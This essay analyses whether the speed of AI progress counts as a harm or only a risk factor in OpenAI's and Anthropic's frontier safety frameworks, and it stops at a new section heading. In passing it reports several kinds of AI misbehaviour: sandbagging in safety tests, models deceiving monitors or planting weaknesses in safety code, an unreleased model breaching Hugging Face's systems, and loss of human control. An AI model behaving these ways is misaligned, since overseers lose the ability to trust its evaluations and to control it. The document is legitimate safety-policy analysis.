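# Whether the Speed of AI Progress Is a Harm or Only a Risk Factor in Catastrophic Risk Frameworks

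## How safety frameworks define harm, and the category defined by speed

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out which abilities of its models it treats as dangerous, how it tests for them, and what it will do when a model has them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a trial version that December, and Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have since written their own. The frameworks began as voluntary promises but have gained some legal weight, because California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now call on large developers to publish them.

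Most of the outcomes the frameworks cover are plainly catastrophic, such as an epidemic that a terrorist starts with an engineered germ, or a cyberattack on industrial systems. OpenAI and Anthropic also include a category for AI systems that do the work of AI researchers, which they define partly by how many times faster AI progress runs than it used to. Very fast progress could be a disaster in itself, something that makes other disasters more likely, or a condition in which a developer's precautions against them stop working. The distinction matters because a developer has to decide, for every category, how bad the outcome would be, how much risk of it to accept, and which safeguards are enough.

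### An ordinary entry: biological weapons

The entry for biological and chemical weapons in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follows the usual structure. It starts with a capability, something a model can do, which here is speeding up biological and chemical research and opening it to more people, including by helping with laboratory work. OpenAI then develops a threat model, a causal path from the capability to a harm. In this case, someone wants a weapon but lacks the skill to make one. A model supplies the skill, and the person makes and releases an agent that kills people.

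OpenAI sets capability thresholds along that path, at which it requires stronger safeguards. The "High" threshold covers abilities that add significantly to existing routes to disaster, and the "Critical" threshold covers abilities that open a new route with no ready precedent. In biology, a model reaches High when it gives novices, people with at most a basic technical background, meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI measures that help against what the same people could do with the tools of 2021, so a model that only repeats what a search engine would have found does not qualify. A model reaches Critical when it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, comparable to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's Class A agents, which include anthrax and smallpox. It also reaches Critical if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can take a biological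 threat through the full production cycle without human involvement.

OpenAI pairs each threshold with a risk of severe harm. The risk at High is that terrorist attacks with known agents become more likely and more frequent. The risk at Critical is that the spread of the ability to create such an agent "could cause millions of deaths". OpenAI requires safeguards before release at High, and already during development at Critical.

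OpenAI tests a model on the stages of making a weapon, from the first idea through acquiring materials to releasing the weapon. It uses versions of the model that almost never refuse a request, because an attacker would try to get round refusals. It treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Its internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the results and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

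Every category in the framework defines its thresholds as levels of ability, so a model can cross the High threshold for biology before anyone has been harmed. The speed category stands out because its associated risk does not include deaths, while the one for biology does.

### Harm, hazard and risk factor

Risk management distinguishes harms, hazards, risks and risk factors. A harm is the bad outcome itself, such as death, injury or property damage. A hazard, or risk source, is something that could cause harm. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A risk factor makes a harm more likely or more severe but is not itself that harm.

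At a chemical plant, for example, a tank of chlorine is a hazard, and the poisoning of workers and neighbours is the harm. A broken gas alarm is a risk factor because it makes a small leak more likely to become a large one, though it poisons no one itself. An engineer would repair the alarm urgently but would not list it among the harms to prevent. In the biological case, a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is the hazard, and the resulting deaths are the harm. Lax checks by the companies that sell synthetic DNA would be a risk factor.

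Whether something counts as a harm or a risk factor depends partly on where the analysis stops. A long power cut is a harm to a household that loses its heating and a risk factor for deaths in a hospital with a faulty generator. The same thing can therefore be both a harm and a risk factor for a different harm, and this may be true of the speed of AI progress.

### Where the developers set the bar

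These frameworks cover only the worst damage that AI might do. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company says it deliberately set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, used the same dollar figure but gave no number of casualties, referring instead to severe harm to or the death of "many individuals". It also expressly included existential risk.

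California's threshold is much lower. The state's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for what the law calls catastrophic risk. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and the European code. Under that framework, systemic risk includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. The financial threshold in the Preparedness Framework is hundreds of times higher.

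The words "single incident" exclude faster AI progress by itself. They cover events such as a laboratory leak or an attack on a power grid. A year in which AI research moves twice as fast as before could meet this bar only through a particular event that it helped cause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets no numerical threshold for catastrophic risk. It uses the term in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic deals with statutory definitions such as California's in separate compliance documents. The closest the policy comes to a figure is in its entry for new biological and chemical weapons, which concerns events with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Because its definition includes destabilising global systems and sets no number, Anthropic has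 more room than OpenAI to treat a sudden upheaval as a catastrophe even where the deaths cannot be counted.

### The speed category at OpenAI

OpenAI calls its version "AI Self-improvement" and defines it as the ability of an AI system to accelerate AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. Like the biological category, it has a High and a Critical level.

A model reaches High when its effect is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", with the researchers' position in 2024 as the baseline. This threshold is defined by productivity and includes no rate of progress. How much faster a laboratory would move if every researcher had such an assistant is an open question. OpenAI lists terrorist attacks as the associated risk in the biological entry, but in the same column for self-improvement it writes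 that the milestone suggests self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate". The company says it will need large investments in safety research, operations and security by the time a model reaches Critical, and must have made significant progress on them by High. High is in effect an early warning of Critical, and OpenAI attaches no harm to it.

OpenAI defines Critical as the point at which a model can improve itself recursively, which it equates with the full automation of AI research and development. Either of two indicators is enough to meet this definition. The leading indicator is an AI agent that works as a research scientist at a superhuman level. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement in models, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024". OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which puts the 2024 baseline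 at about twenty weeks. The pace must also hold for several months.

Under the associated risk for Critical, OpenAI writes that if AI research sped up greatly, new abilities and new dangers could soon appear so quickly that its "current oversight practices are insufficient" for finding and reducing the dangers, including the risk of losing human control of the AI system itself. In this threat model, AI does the research, research speeds up, new abilities arrive faster, and the people who check them fall behind. OpenAI does not describe the next step, in which something the checkers missed injures people or destroys property. Loss of human control comes closest, but OpenAI presents it as one example of the risks that oversight might fail to catch.

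### The speed category at Anthropic

The "Automated R&D in key domains" threshold in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy covers AI systems that can fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, first-rate teams of human researchers. The key domains are those where fast progress could threaten international security or cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, it tests for this only in AI research, because that work suits the current strengths of AI systems, it is easier to assess than other fields, and its acceleration could very quickly bring on all the other threats in the policy.

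Either of two conditions is enough to cross the threshold. The substitution condition is met if Anthropic's models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of being competitive. This condition does not involve measuring speed. A model that could do all the work would meet it even if the company had not yet put the model to use.

The acceleration condition requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress in the overall capabilities of AI at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and also at double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that the doubling comes in large part from automating research or engineering, rather than from more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity, so that a continuing trend would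 probably bring still greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years of baseline progress in one year. Anthropic illustrates this with "effective scaleup", the product of growth in computing power and growth in the efficiency of algorithms. If each grows threefold in a baseline year, the effective scaleup is 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years multiply to 9 × 9 = 81, so a year at double speed has an effective scaleup of about 81 rather than 18. Anthropic adds that doubling what goes into research, for example by making researchers twice as productive, does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

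Under the policy, any model that crosses the threshold also counts as "highly capable". Anthropic's rules on outside review of its risk reports are tied to that label, as are its conditional promises to delay development when rivals are far behind or demonstrably careful.

The table sets the speed entries beside the two levels of the biological one.

| Entry | Capability threshold | Associated risk, as the developer describes it | Harm at the end of the path |
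|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Meaningful help for novices in creating known threats | Terrorist attacks by non-state actors become likelier and more frequent | Casualties of an attack |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | An expert can develop a dangerous new agent, or the model completes the production cycle without a human | The ability to create an agent of Class A severity spreads | "millions of deaths" |
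| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, High | Every researcher gains the equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate" | None given |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, Critical | A superhuman research scientist, or a model generation in one fifth of the 2024 time for several months | New capabilities and risks emerge faster than oversight can deal with them | None given, apart from possible loss of human control |
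| Anthropic, automated R&D | Models can replace all research staff, or AI progress doubles largely because of AI | Other threats in the policy "develop very quickly" | Threats to international security, disruption of the balance of power |

The speed entries differ from the rest a little less sharply than the biological example suggests. In its cybersecurity entry, OpenAI warns that a model at the High threshold with enough autonomy to get past sandboxes and monitoring "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". That is a failure of oversight, much like the one in the self-improvement entry. At the Critical threshold, however, OpenAI also describes a more familiar kind of harm, catastrophe from the hacking of military or industrial systems.

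OpenAI also classifies self-improvement in a second way, in its compliance document for California and the European Union. The document has four risk categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Self-improvement is not a separate category but is listed as a possible source of loss of control, alongside deception and misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developers did not intend). The tiers for loss of control describe how autonomous a model is and how well it can evade monitoring, and none refers to the pace of progress. When it published the document on 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, so the older classification still stands. But when the company had to fit its risks to a legal definition based on incidents, it recorded self-improvement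 as a source of harm.

### How the category arose

OpenAI's earlier framework included self-improvement in a wider category called "Model Autonomy". Version 2, of 15 April 2025, split this category into three. AI Self-improvement became a Tracked Category, which means that OpenAI tests covered models for it before release and prepares safeguards. Long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions without direction) and autonomous replication (a model's ability to survive, copy itself and gather resources) became Research Categories, which OpenAI continues to study. OpenAI said it separated self-improvement because it needed its own tests and posed a distinct risk, "a hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities" whose consequences could be severely harmful and hard to predict. A Tracked Category must meet five criteria, and OpenAI evidently judged that self-improvement did.

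Two other decisions in the same revision make that judgement more striking. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, saying that its risks did not fit the definition of severe harm. It also said that the Research Categories include capabilities that "do not cause direct risks themselves" but might weaken the safeguards against the tracked dangers, such as sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in safety tests from how it performs in real use. A reader who knew only the risk associated with self-improvement, that oversight could fall behind, might have expected to find self-improvement in the Research Categories.

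Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for autonomous replication. Version 2.0, released in October 2024, reduced this to a checkpoint that prompts further testing and added a threshold for systems that can significantly advance AI development. Anthropic's reason was that such systems could bring rapid and unpredictable advances, "potentially outpacing our ability to evaluate and address emerging risks". It also saw them as an early sign that AI might soon automate research in other fields. OpenAI used very similar wording six months later.

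On 31 March 2025 Anthropic split that threshold into a lower level for fully automating entry-level AI research and a higher one for dramatically accelerating the rate of effective scaling. The two levels were based on different threat models, and Anthropic explained in a note to version 2.2, of May 2025, that those for the lower level mostly involved AI systems sabotaging the company from within. Harm from sabotage does not depend on the speed of AI progress, and version 3.4 has a separate entry for it.

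The rewrite of 24 February 2026 (version 3.0) defined the speed threshold as AI compressing two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. After readers pointed out that this was ambiguous, Anthropic (2026) clarified in version 3.1, of 2 April, that it meant the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers.

Under Version 3.4, effective on 8 July 2026, AI can double the rate of progress compared with a world without it and still not cross the threshold, provided that progress only continues at its previous pace. For example, progress might have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, and the tools might bring it back up. Anthropic decided that such a case does not cross the threshold because there might be good reason to expect the trend to continue at the same pace. The company says that the threshold is meant to catch the onset of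 dramatic recursive self-improvement and that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### The texts in force

Version 3.4 appears to be Anthropic's current text, but the company issued five versions between late February and early July 2026 and may well revise it again.

OpenAI's position is less settled because the company has said it will change its framework. It announced this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was already under way. The existing thresholds stayed in use meanwhile. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that the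 model had met the Critical cybersecurity threshold of the Preparedness Framework. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave guidelines for structured, evidence-based arguments that a training run is safe, and the company was still working on a framework to codify them. On 5 November, OpenAI applied the Critical rating again, to a specialised model, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

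OpenAI does not seem to have replaced version 2 of its Preparedness Framework (April 2025) by the end of November 2026, so that version, including its self-improvement entry, is very probably still in force. A policy essay that OpenAI published on 30 November suggests what may come next. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI wants the whole industry to show that its safeguards are sufficient before it passes each successive capability threshold. The company sees "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the most promising basis for these thresholds. Such thresholds would mark how capable a model is, regardless of how quickly it got there.

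### A rate in place of a harm

Unlike the other entries, the one defined by speed ends in a rate rather than a harm. In the biological entry, a model's ability leads to a weapon and the weapon to millions of deaths, so anyone who doubts that the category belongs in the framework can dispute a particular link. In OpenAI's self-improvement entry, the model's ability leads to faster research, which overstretches oversight, and the entry names no later harm. Anthropic's wording goes somewhat further, since a disrupted balance of power is at least recognisably bad, but its acceleration condition is still a doubling of speed. Either some later event has to turn the speed into deaths or damage, in which case another entry in the same framework may already cover that event, or the speed itself must count as the damage.

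## The case that speed is only a risk factor

Someone can share all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's fears about very fast AI progress and still think both companies are wrong to classify it as a catastrophic risk. On this view, the pace of progress is like a broken gas alarm at a chemical plant. It makes disasters more likely or larger, and a developer has good reason to watch it, but a list of catastrophic risks should contain the disasters themselves.

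The European Union's code of practice, an industry report and an academic taxonomy all sort AI risks in ways that fit this view, but none contains an argument for it. The case against the speed category is therefore largely reconstructed from how those documents work and from OpenAI's own rules for choosing categories.

### Varying only the speed

Suppose AI developers could build the same sequence of models in either ten years or five, and exactly the same catastrophes would happen either way. The same engineered germ would kill the same number of people, the same cyberattack would bring down the same power grid, and the same AI system would escape its developer's control and do the same damage. Since only the speed differs, any extra harm in the five-year future would have to come from speed itself.

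Suppose two futures have equal casualties and dollar losses, but AI progresses faster in one. Under OpenAI's definition of severe harm, the faster future contains no additional harm. Someone might point to workers who had five years to retrain instead of ten, or to a government that fell because it couldn't keep up with events. A critic of treating speed as a harm can answer that unemployment and political collapse are separate harms, which the comparison should also hold equal. The two futures then differ only in when things happen, and good things such as new medicines also arrive earlier in the faster one. By contrast, if two futures differ only in that one has a thousand more deaths, the difference is plainly a harm.

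Anthropic's acceleration condition gives the critic some further support, because it counts a doubling of progress only where automated research is plausibly a large part of the cause. If two years of progress in one year were bad in itself, it would be equally bad whatever its cause. Anthropic's concern with the cause makes more sense if the doubling is a sign that AI is improving AI in a process that keeps speeding up.

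The best reply is that the same test would exclude biological weapons, which few people would strike from a safety framework. With every epidemic held fixed, a change in how much biology the models know does no harm, because that knowledge injures nobody until someone uses it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) divides each of six catastrophic risks into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological and similar weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Developers' frameworks set their thresholds at the hazard, so the speed category cannot be faulted for having a threshold that describes something harmless in itself.

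The critic can accept this and look at the rest of the chain. If the hazard is a model that automates AI research, the event that follows would have to be an epidemic, an attack or an escape from control, and each of those already has its own chain. Chin's six risks are weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. Faster AI progress is not among them. The omission is weak evidence by itself, because Chin chose commonly discussed risks and concedes that the line between a hazard and other sources of risk is partly subjective. But the argument is now stronger than the observation that speed does not injure anyone directly, because speed, unlike biological skill, seems to lead only to harms that belong to other risks.

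Defenders of the category can also object that nobody could change the speed and hold the catastrophes fixed, because the worry is that speed changes them. Smoking would look harmless too if one held the number of cancers and heart attacks constant. The objection is a fair warning against treating the test as reassurance, but it doesn't change the classification, since smoking is a textbook risk factor. To overturn the classification, a defender has to claim that something of value is lost even when no catastrophe follows, and the most likely candidate is the time people have to respond.

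### Counting the same deaths twice

If speed does its damage through other harms, a framework that lists it beside them may count the same deaths twice. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer puts the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic over the next five years at 4 per cent if AI keeps its usual pace, and at 6 per cent if the pace doubles, because vaccines and checks on DNA orders would lag further behind. A developer who expects the pace to double should enter 6 per cent under biology. If it also enters the extra 2 percentage points under speed, it counts them twice and overstates the risk as 8 per cent.

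Expert surveys show how much overlap between risks can matter. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the judgements of 272 specialists on 24 AI risks for 2025 to 2030. These include weapons, cyberattacks and "competitive dynamics", meaning that developers and states race to build AI at the expense of safety. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as over a million deaths, if the world carried on as usual. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. If they all described the same few events, it could be only a little over 10 per cent. The paper does not combine the figures, and doing so would require knowing how often a reckless race leads to a catastrophe through weapons, which the list already counts separately.

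Defenders of treating speed as its own category reply that OpenAI does not add its categories together, so nothing is counted twice. Its Safety Advisory Group checks, for each category, whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are enough. Two thresholds that guard against the same deaths are then redundant, which is often welcome in safety work. Double counting is still a problem when a company ranks its categories by severity or divides a safety budget among them, because speed would then be weighted for harms already counted under biology and cyber.

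OpenAI guards against this kind of overlap elsewhere in the Preparedness Framework. It defines autonomous replication by the severe harm that a model could cause "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". A model that copied itself across the internet and then built a pathogen would therefore fall under biology. If OpenAI added the same words to its self-improvement entry, the entry would no longer cover epidemics and cyberattacks that resulted from faster research, and would mainly cover the loss of human control.

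That remainder matters because the Preparedness Framework has no Tracked Category for loss of control. The deaths that an uncontrolled system might cause are therefore not already on OpenAI's list under another heading, so the double-counting objection is much weaker against OpenAI. But the self-improvement category is then on the list because of loss of control, and speed is only one way that loss could happen. OpenAI's compliance document, which files self-improvement under loss of control, supports this reading. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI described the same sequence in a September 2026 blog post. It wrote that AI might advance faster than people can understand or supervise, that people might then lose practical control over its development, and that "from here" AI could become a danger to them.

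The objection applies more strongly to Anthropic. Of the threats that the company fears faster AI research would bring on, only disruption of the global balance of power is clearly additional. The others have their own entries in its policy.

Another defence of listing speed separately is that the other entries leave out its effects. The biological thresholds describe what a model can help someone do, and they are the same whether the world has had five years to prepare or five months. An analyst who estimated the biological risk at the ordinary pace would miss the extra 2 points in the example above, and an entry for speed would at least record them. The critic would rather correct the biological estimate, because the deaths come from that risk. That is cleaner in principle, but someone would have to estimate how the pace changes each of the other risks.

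### Self-improvement against OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's criteria for adding a category offer a more concrete test. The company tracks a capability if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. When it made self-improvement a Tracked Category, it called the risk "plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable", which covers three of the five criteria. It mentioned severity and measurement only in passing and did not assess the criteria one by one.

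OpenAI counts a risk as plausible if one can identify a causal pathway to a severe harm "in the capability area". In the pathway for self-improvement, automated research speeds up progress, oversight then fails and, according to the September post, loss of control follows. Supporters of strict rules admit that researchers have not worked out this pathway in much detail. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), which proposes safeguards against AI systems that do AI research on their own, reports "limited analysis" of the specific risks and how they arise. But *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, counts even an unlikely risk as credible if there is a believable route to extreme harm. Self-improvement meets that low standard. It is less clear that the resulting harm lies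 in the capability area, since an epidemic that oversight failed to prevent would normally belong to biology.

The self-improvement category has more trouble meeting the measurability criterion. OpenAI requires evaluations of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm", but it describes the danger here as a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration". The company can test how well a model carries out research tasks. It can also time the interval between model generations, though only after the acceleration has lasted for months. Neither measurement shows how close oversight is to failing, because that also depends on how many people check the models and how much AI helps them. Biological evaluations track the harm more closely, since a model that guides novices past the hard steps of making a pathogen has removed a known obstacle to an attack. One could object that biological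 tests are proxies too, and that the time between model generations is easier to measure than a terrorist's intentions. Even so, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the Tracked Categories as areas with "mature evaluations", which fits biology better than self-improvement.

OpenAI's severity criterion requires a plausible threat model within the capability area that would create severe harm, but the harm need not be unique to that area. Self-improvement meets this criterion only because it could lead to a later event, loss of control over a powerful system, that could kill thousands of people. Nobody could say how many deaths a doubling of the pace of AI progress amounts to on its own, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm provides no way to convert a rate into casualties or dollars.

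The "net new" criterion concerns outcomes that nobody could bring about, at the same scale or for the same cost, with the tools of 2021. The self-improvement category meets it if the outcome is the acceleration itself. No laboratory in 2021 could have automated its research staff, and no amount of hiring or spending was likely to make progress five times as fast and keep it there. But OpenAI's other criteria concern harms, and a critic could read this one the same way. The relevant outcome would then be loss of control, which is probably also new, since the systems of 2021 were far too weak for anyone to fear losing control of them in this sense.

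The last criterion requires that the harm be immediate or that no feasible measure could remedy it. An acceleration in research meets neither condition. It builds up over months, and a developer can end its own acceleration by stopping its training runs. OpenAI's instruction for a model at the Critical level of self-improvement is to halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards, which presupposes that halting is possible. A released germ cannot be recalled in any comparable way. OpenAI's phrase "potentially irremediable" is still fairly easy to defend. Slowing down does not remove abilities models have already gained, a halt at one company does not bind its rivals, and a developer that has lost control of its systems may be unable to order a halt. These are good reasons to fear what acceleration produces, but they show that the abilities and the loss of control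 might be permanent, while the rate itself remains the easiest part of the chain to reverse.

Setting aside the doubt over measurement, OpenAI can therefore defend its decision under its own rules by pointing to the events that self-improvement might cause. The decision is much harder to defend if the acceleration itself is supposed to be the harm.

### The categories OpenAI left out

OpenAI may be inconsistent in how it treats related capabilities. It has two reasons for placing a capability among the Research Categories. One is that the capability could undermine safeguards without causing direct risks itself, and the other is that nobody can yet measure it rigorously. The risk OpenAI attaches to self-improvement, that oversight falls behind, is very close to the first reason.

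OpenAI does not say which reason applies to which category, but two of the five look like clear cases of capabilities that weaken safeguards. Sandbagging makes evaluations unreliable. Undermining Safeguards covers models that deceive their monitors, cooperate with other models against them, or plant weaknesses in safety code. In both cases, OpenAI proposes to change how it handles the tracked dangers. If a model might be sandbagging, OpenAI would either find a test that overcomes it or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's true ability. If a model tends to undermine safeguards, the argument that it is safe must hold up despite that tendency. A critic could treat speed the same way and require every safeguard against biological or cyber misuse to work at the actual pace of AI progress.

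OpenAI could reply that its cybersecurity category already covers a threat to safeguards, since a model might hack its way past monitoring. That reply is weakened by the fact that hacking also causes severe harm directly. A better defence is that self-improvement is a broader threat than sandbagging. Sandbagging makes the tests of a particular model unreliable, whereas an acceleration shortens the time for testing every later model. This is a strong reason to give speed more attention than sandbagging, but it does not make speed a direct risk.

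OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is another awkward comparison. The 2023 version of its framework had a Critical level for models that could produce content persuasive enough to move almost anyone to act on a belief. When OpenAI dropped the category for not fitting its definition of severe harm, it also wrote that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Both points apply at least as well to the speed of AI progress, since a rate has no death toll of its own and a single developer cannot settle how fast the whole industry moves. If persuasion fails to qualify because its harms are diffuse and pass through other people's decisions, then self-improvement seems to need a more definite harm than the one OpenAI gave.

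The comparison could equally show that OpenAI was wrong about persuasion. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the company's reasons for dropping the category unconvincing. He agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but thought OpenAI still had to address the risk too. The EU code kept harmful manipulation on its short list of systemic risks. To be consistent, OpenAI must therefore treat persuasion and self-improvement alike or explain the difference. The natural explanation is that self-improvement might lead to loss of control far more directly than persuasion would.

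### How others classify it

The EU's code most clearly separates risks from their sources. Independent experts drafted the relevant part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, as a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The chapter names four systemic risks that a developer must consider, the same four that OpenAI uses as categories in its compliance document. It separately lists *sources* of systemic risk, which are factors that might give rise to it alone or in combination. A model's abilities to improve itself and to automate AI research are on this second list. Neither is one of the four risks, although the chapter mentions self-improvement and the autonomous creation of AI models as possible origins of loss of control.

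A place on the list of sources is weak evidence by itself, because the code lists every dangerous ability as a source, including offensive cyber skills and the ability to help with weapons. Self-improvement differs from these because the list of risks has no matching entry for it. Cyber skill leads to cyber offence and weapons skill leads to weapons attacks, but self-improvement leads to loss of control, a risk it shares with deception, power-seeking and several other sources. The same asymmetry appears in Chin's chains of hazard, event and consequence, and it is the best evidence in the code for the critic's position.

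The code also lists "high velocity" among the characteristics that can contribute to making a risk systemic, explaining that such a risk can materialise quickly and outpace the measures against it. Velocity here means how fast a harm unfolds rather than how fast AI improves, so a fast-spreading epidemic has high velocity even if AI research stands still. Still, the code shows how a classification can treat speed as an important property of a risk without making it a separate risk.

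The code also allows the opposite conclusion, however. Developers must consider risks beyond the four specified, including risks to society as a whole, such as the concentration of power and threats to economic security. A developer could decide that a sudden acceleration in AI is one of these risks to society. The drafters also had to work within the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires a significant impact on the EU market, so their list reflects the law's limits as well as their own view of what counts as a risk.

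The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, takes a similar approach. Its report identifies three areas on which developers' frameworks are converging: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyber threats, and advanced autonomous behaviour. It puts rapidly self-improving systems in the third area because they could compress "timelines for addressing other risks" and outpace governance. Describing speed by its effect on "other risks" comes close to defining it as a risk factor, yet the Forum still includes rapid self-improvement among the things frameworks should address. The report therefore supports the critic's view that speed is a risk factor, but not the view that frameworks should drop it.

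California's law supports treating speed as a risk factor more clearly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* summarises the statute's catastrophic risks, which include casualties, financial damage, expert help with weapons of mass destruction, crimes or cyberattacks that an AI commits without meaningful human involvement, and escape from the control of a developer or user. None of these is a rate of progress. The law does cover many kinds of contributing causes, but it judges them by the resulting deaths and damage. According to a California Assembly analysis, the definition covers a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a model when this will "materially contribute" to the casualties. A company that used a model to speed up its own research could be covered if a catastrophe followed.

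The list of 24 risks that Saeri and colleagues used, by contrast, has a separate entry for competitive dynamics, which the experts ranked among the five risks likely to do the most severe harm, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. A competitive race harms people only through what the competitors neglect, so the panel was evidently willing to treat something very like a risk factor as a risk. The list helps researchers and companies decide what deserves their attention, and overlap between entries matters little for that purpose. OpenAI, however, uses its categories to decide which safeguards a model needs before the company may proceed, so it has to know which harm each safeguard is supposed to prevent.

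## The case that rapid acceleration is a catastrophic risk in its own right

Critics who call speed only a risk factor compare a slow future with a fast one in which the same catastrophes occur. They assume that these catastrophes can be listed in advance, and that a catastrophe is an event with countable deaths or losses rather than a lasting loss of the ability to deal with events. Those who consider acceleration a catastrophic risk can dispute both assumptions.

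### Harms that nobody has listed

OpenAI's worry about a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration" implies an argument that the company did not develop. The argument would be that a list of harms covers only what its drafters could foresee. Faster progress brings new abilities before anyone has studied what people could do with them, or what AI systems might do with them unprompted, and some of those abilities will probably be dangerous in ways the list leaves out. Because a developer cannot set a threshold for an ability that nobody has thought of, it can use a threshold for the rate at which new abilities arrive as a substitute.

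Anthropic seems to accept something like the view that rapid acceleration is itself a catastrophic risk, since it warns that faster AI research could bring on the threats listed in its policy "(and more)".

The argument escapes the charge of double counting, because a developer has no existing estimate to raise for a danger without an entry.

Developers' lists of dangers change quickly even at the present pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, compares the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy with its predecessor. Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear risks, along with its references to cyber operations, and added sabotage by AI systems. It gave no reason for the removals, and Williams and Freund suggest that it may have come to think those risks unlikely to be catastrophic. Six months later, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity. Anthropic had considered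 cyber operations before leaving them out, so the episode shows a disagreement about severity more than a failure to foresee the risk, but it also shows how soon a list can look incomplete. OpenAI has apparently kept the same three Tracked Categories from April 2025 to the end of November 2026. At five times the usual pace, the progress of those nineteen months would take about four.

There are also technical reasons to expect surprises. *An Alien Mind* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes AI as "grown more than designed". Pachocki writes that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. Current methods also tend to improve easily measured abilities faster than others. As models overtake people in more respects, it becomes harder to tell exactly how capable they are.

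Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary progress produces one dangerous, unlisted ability every two years, and that people need a year to recognise it and guard against it. At any moment, there are then on average 0.5 such abilities that people have yet to guard against. If progress doubles in speed and people respond no faster, the average rises to 1, and at five times the speed it rises to 2.5. If people also respond five times faster, it falls back to 0.5. The argument therefore depends on people's response lagging behind progress. OpenAI and Pachocki fear this lag, but nobody has measured it.

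Critics can object that OpenAI's own rules call for a causal pathway to a severe harm, and that a harm nobody can name has no such pathway. Defenders can reply that OpenAI has described every step up to the failure of oversight and left only the last one unspecified. Whether that satisfies the rule depends on how strictly one reads it, and OpenAI did not apply it strictly to itself.

Another objection is that a developer could look for unlisted dangers directly. Under the European code, developers are already supposed to consider risks beyond the four it names. An open-ended search would catch a strange new ability in a slow year as well as a fast one, while a speed threshold would miss it in a slow year. But the search takes time, and acceleration leaves less of it, so the two measures work better together.

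The objection that unforeseen consequences may be good is harder to answer. Pachocki thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence against other AI. Unpredictability alone does not favour caution, so those who consider rapid acceleration a catastrophic risk in its own right need a further reason to think that the bad surprises matter more. The usual reason is that some of them may be permanent.

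Even if the argument from unlisted harms succeeds, it justifies including speed in the framework only as the best available sign of those harms, not as a harm itself.

### Catastrophe as the loss of the ability to respond

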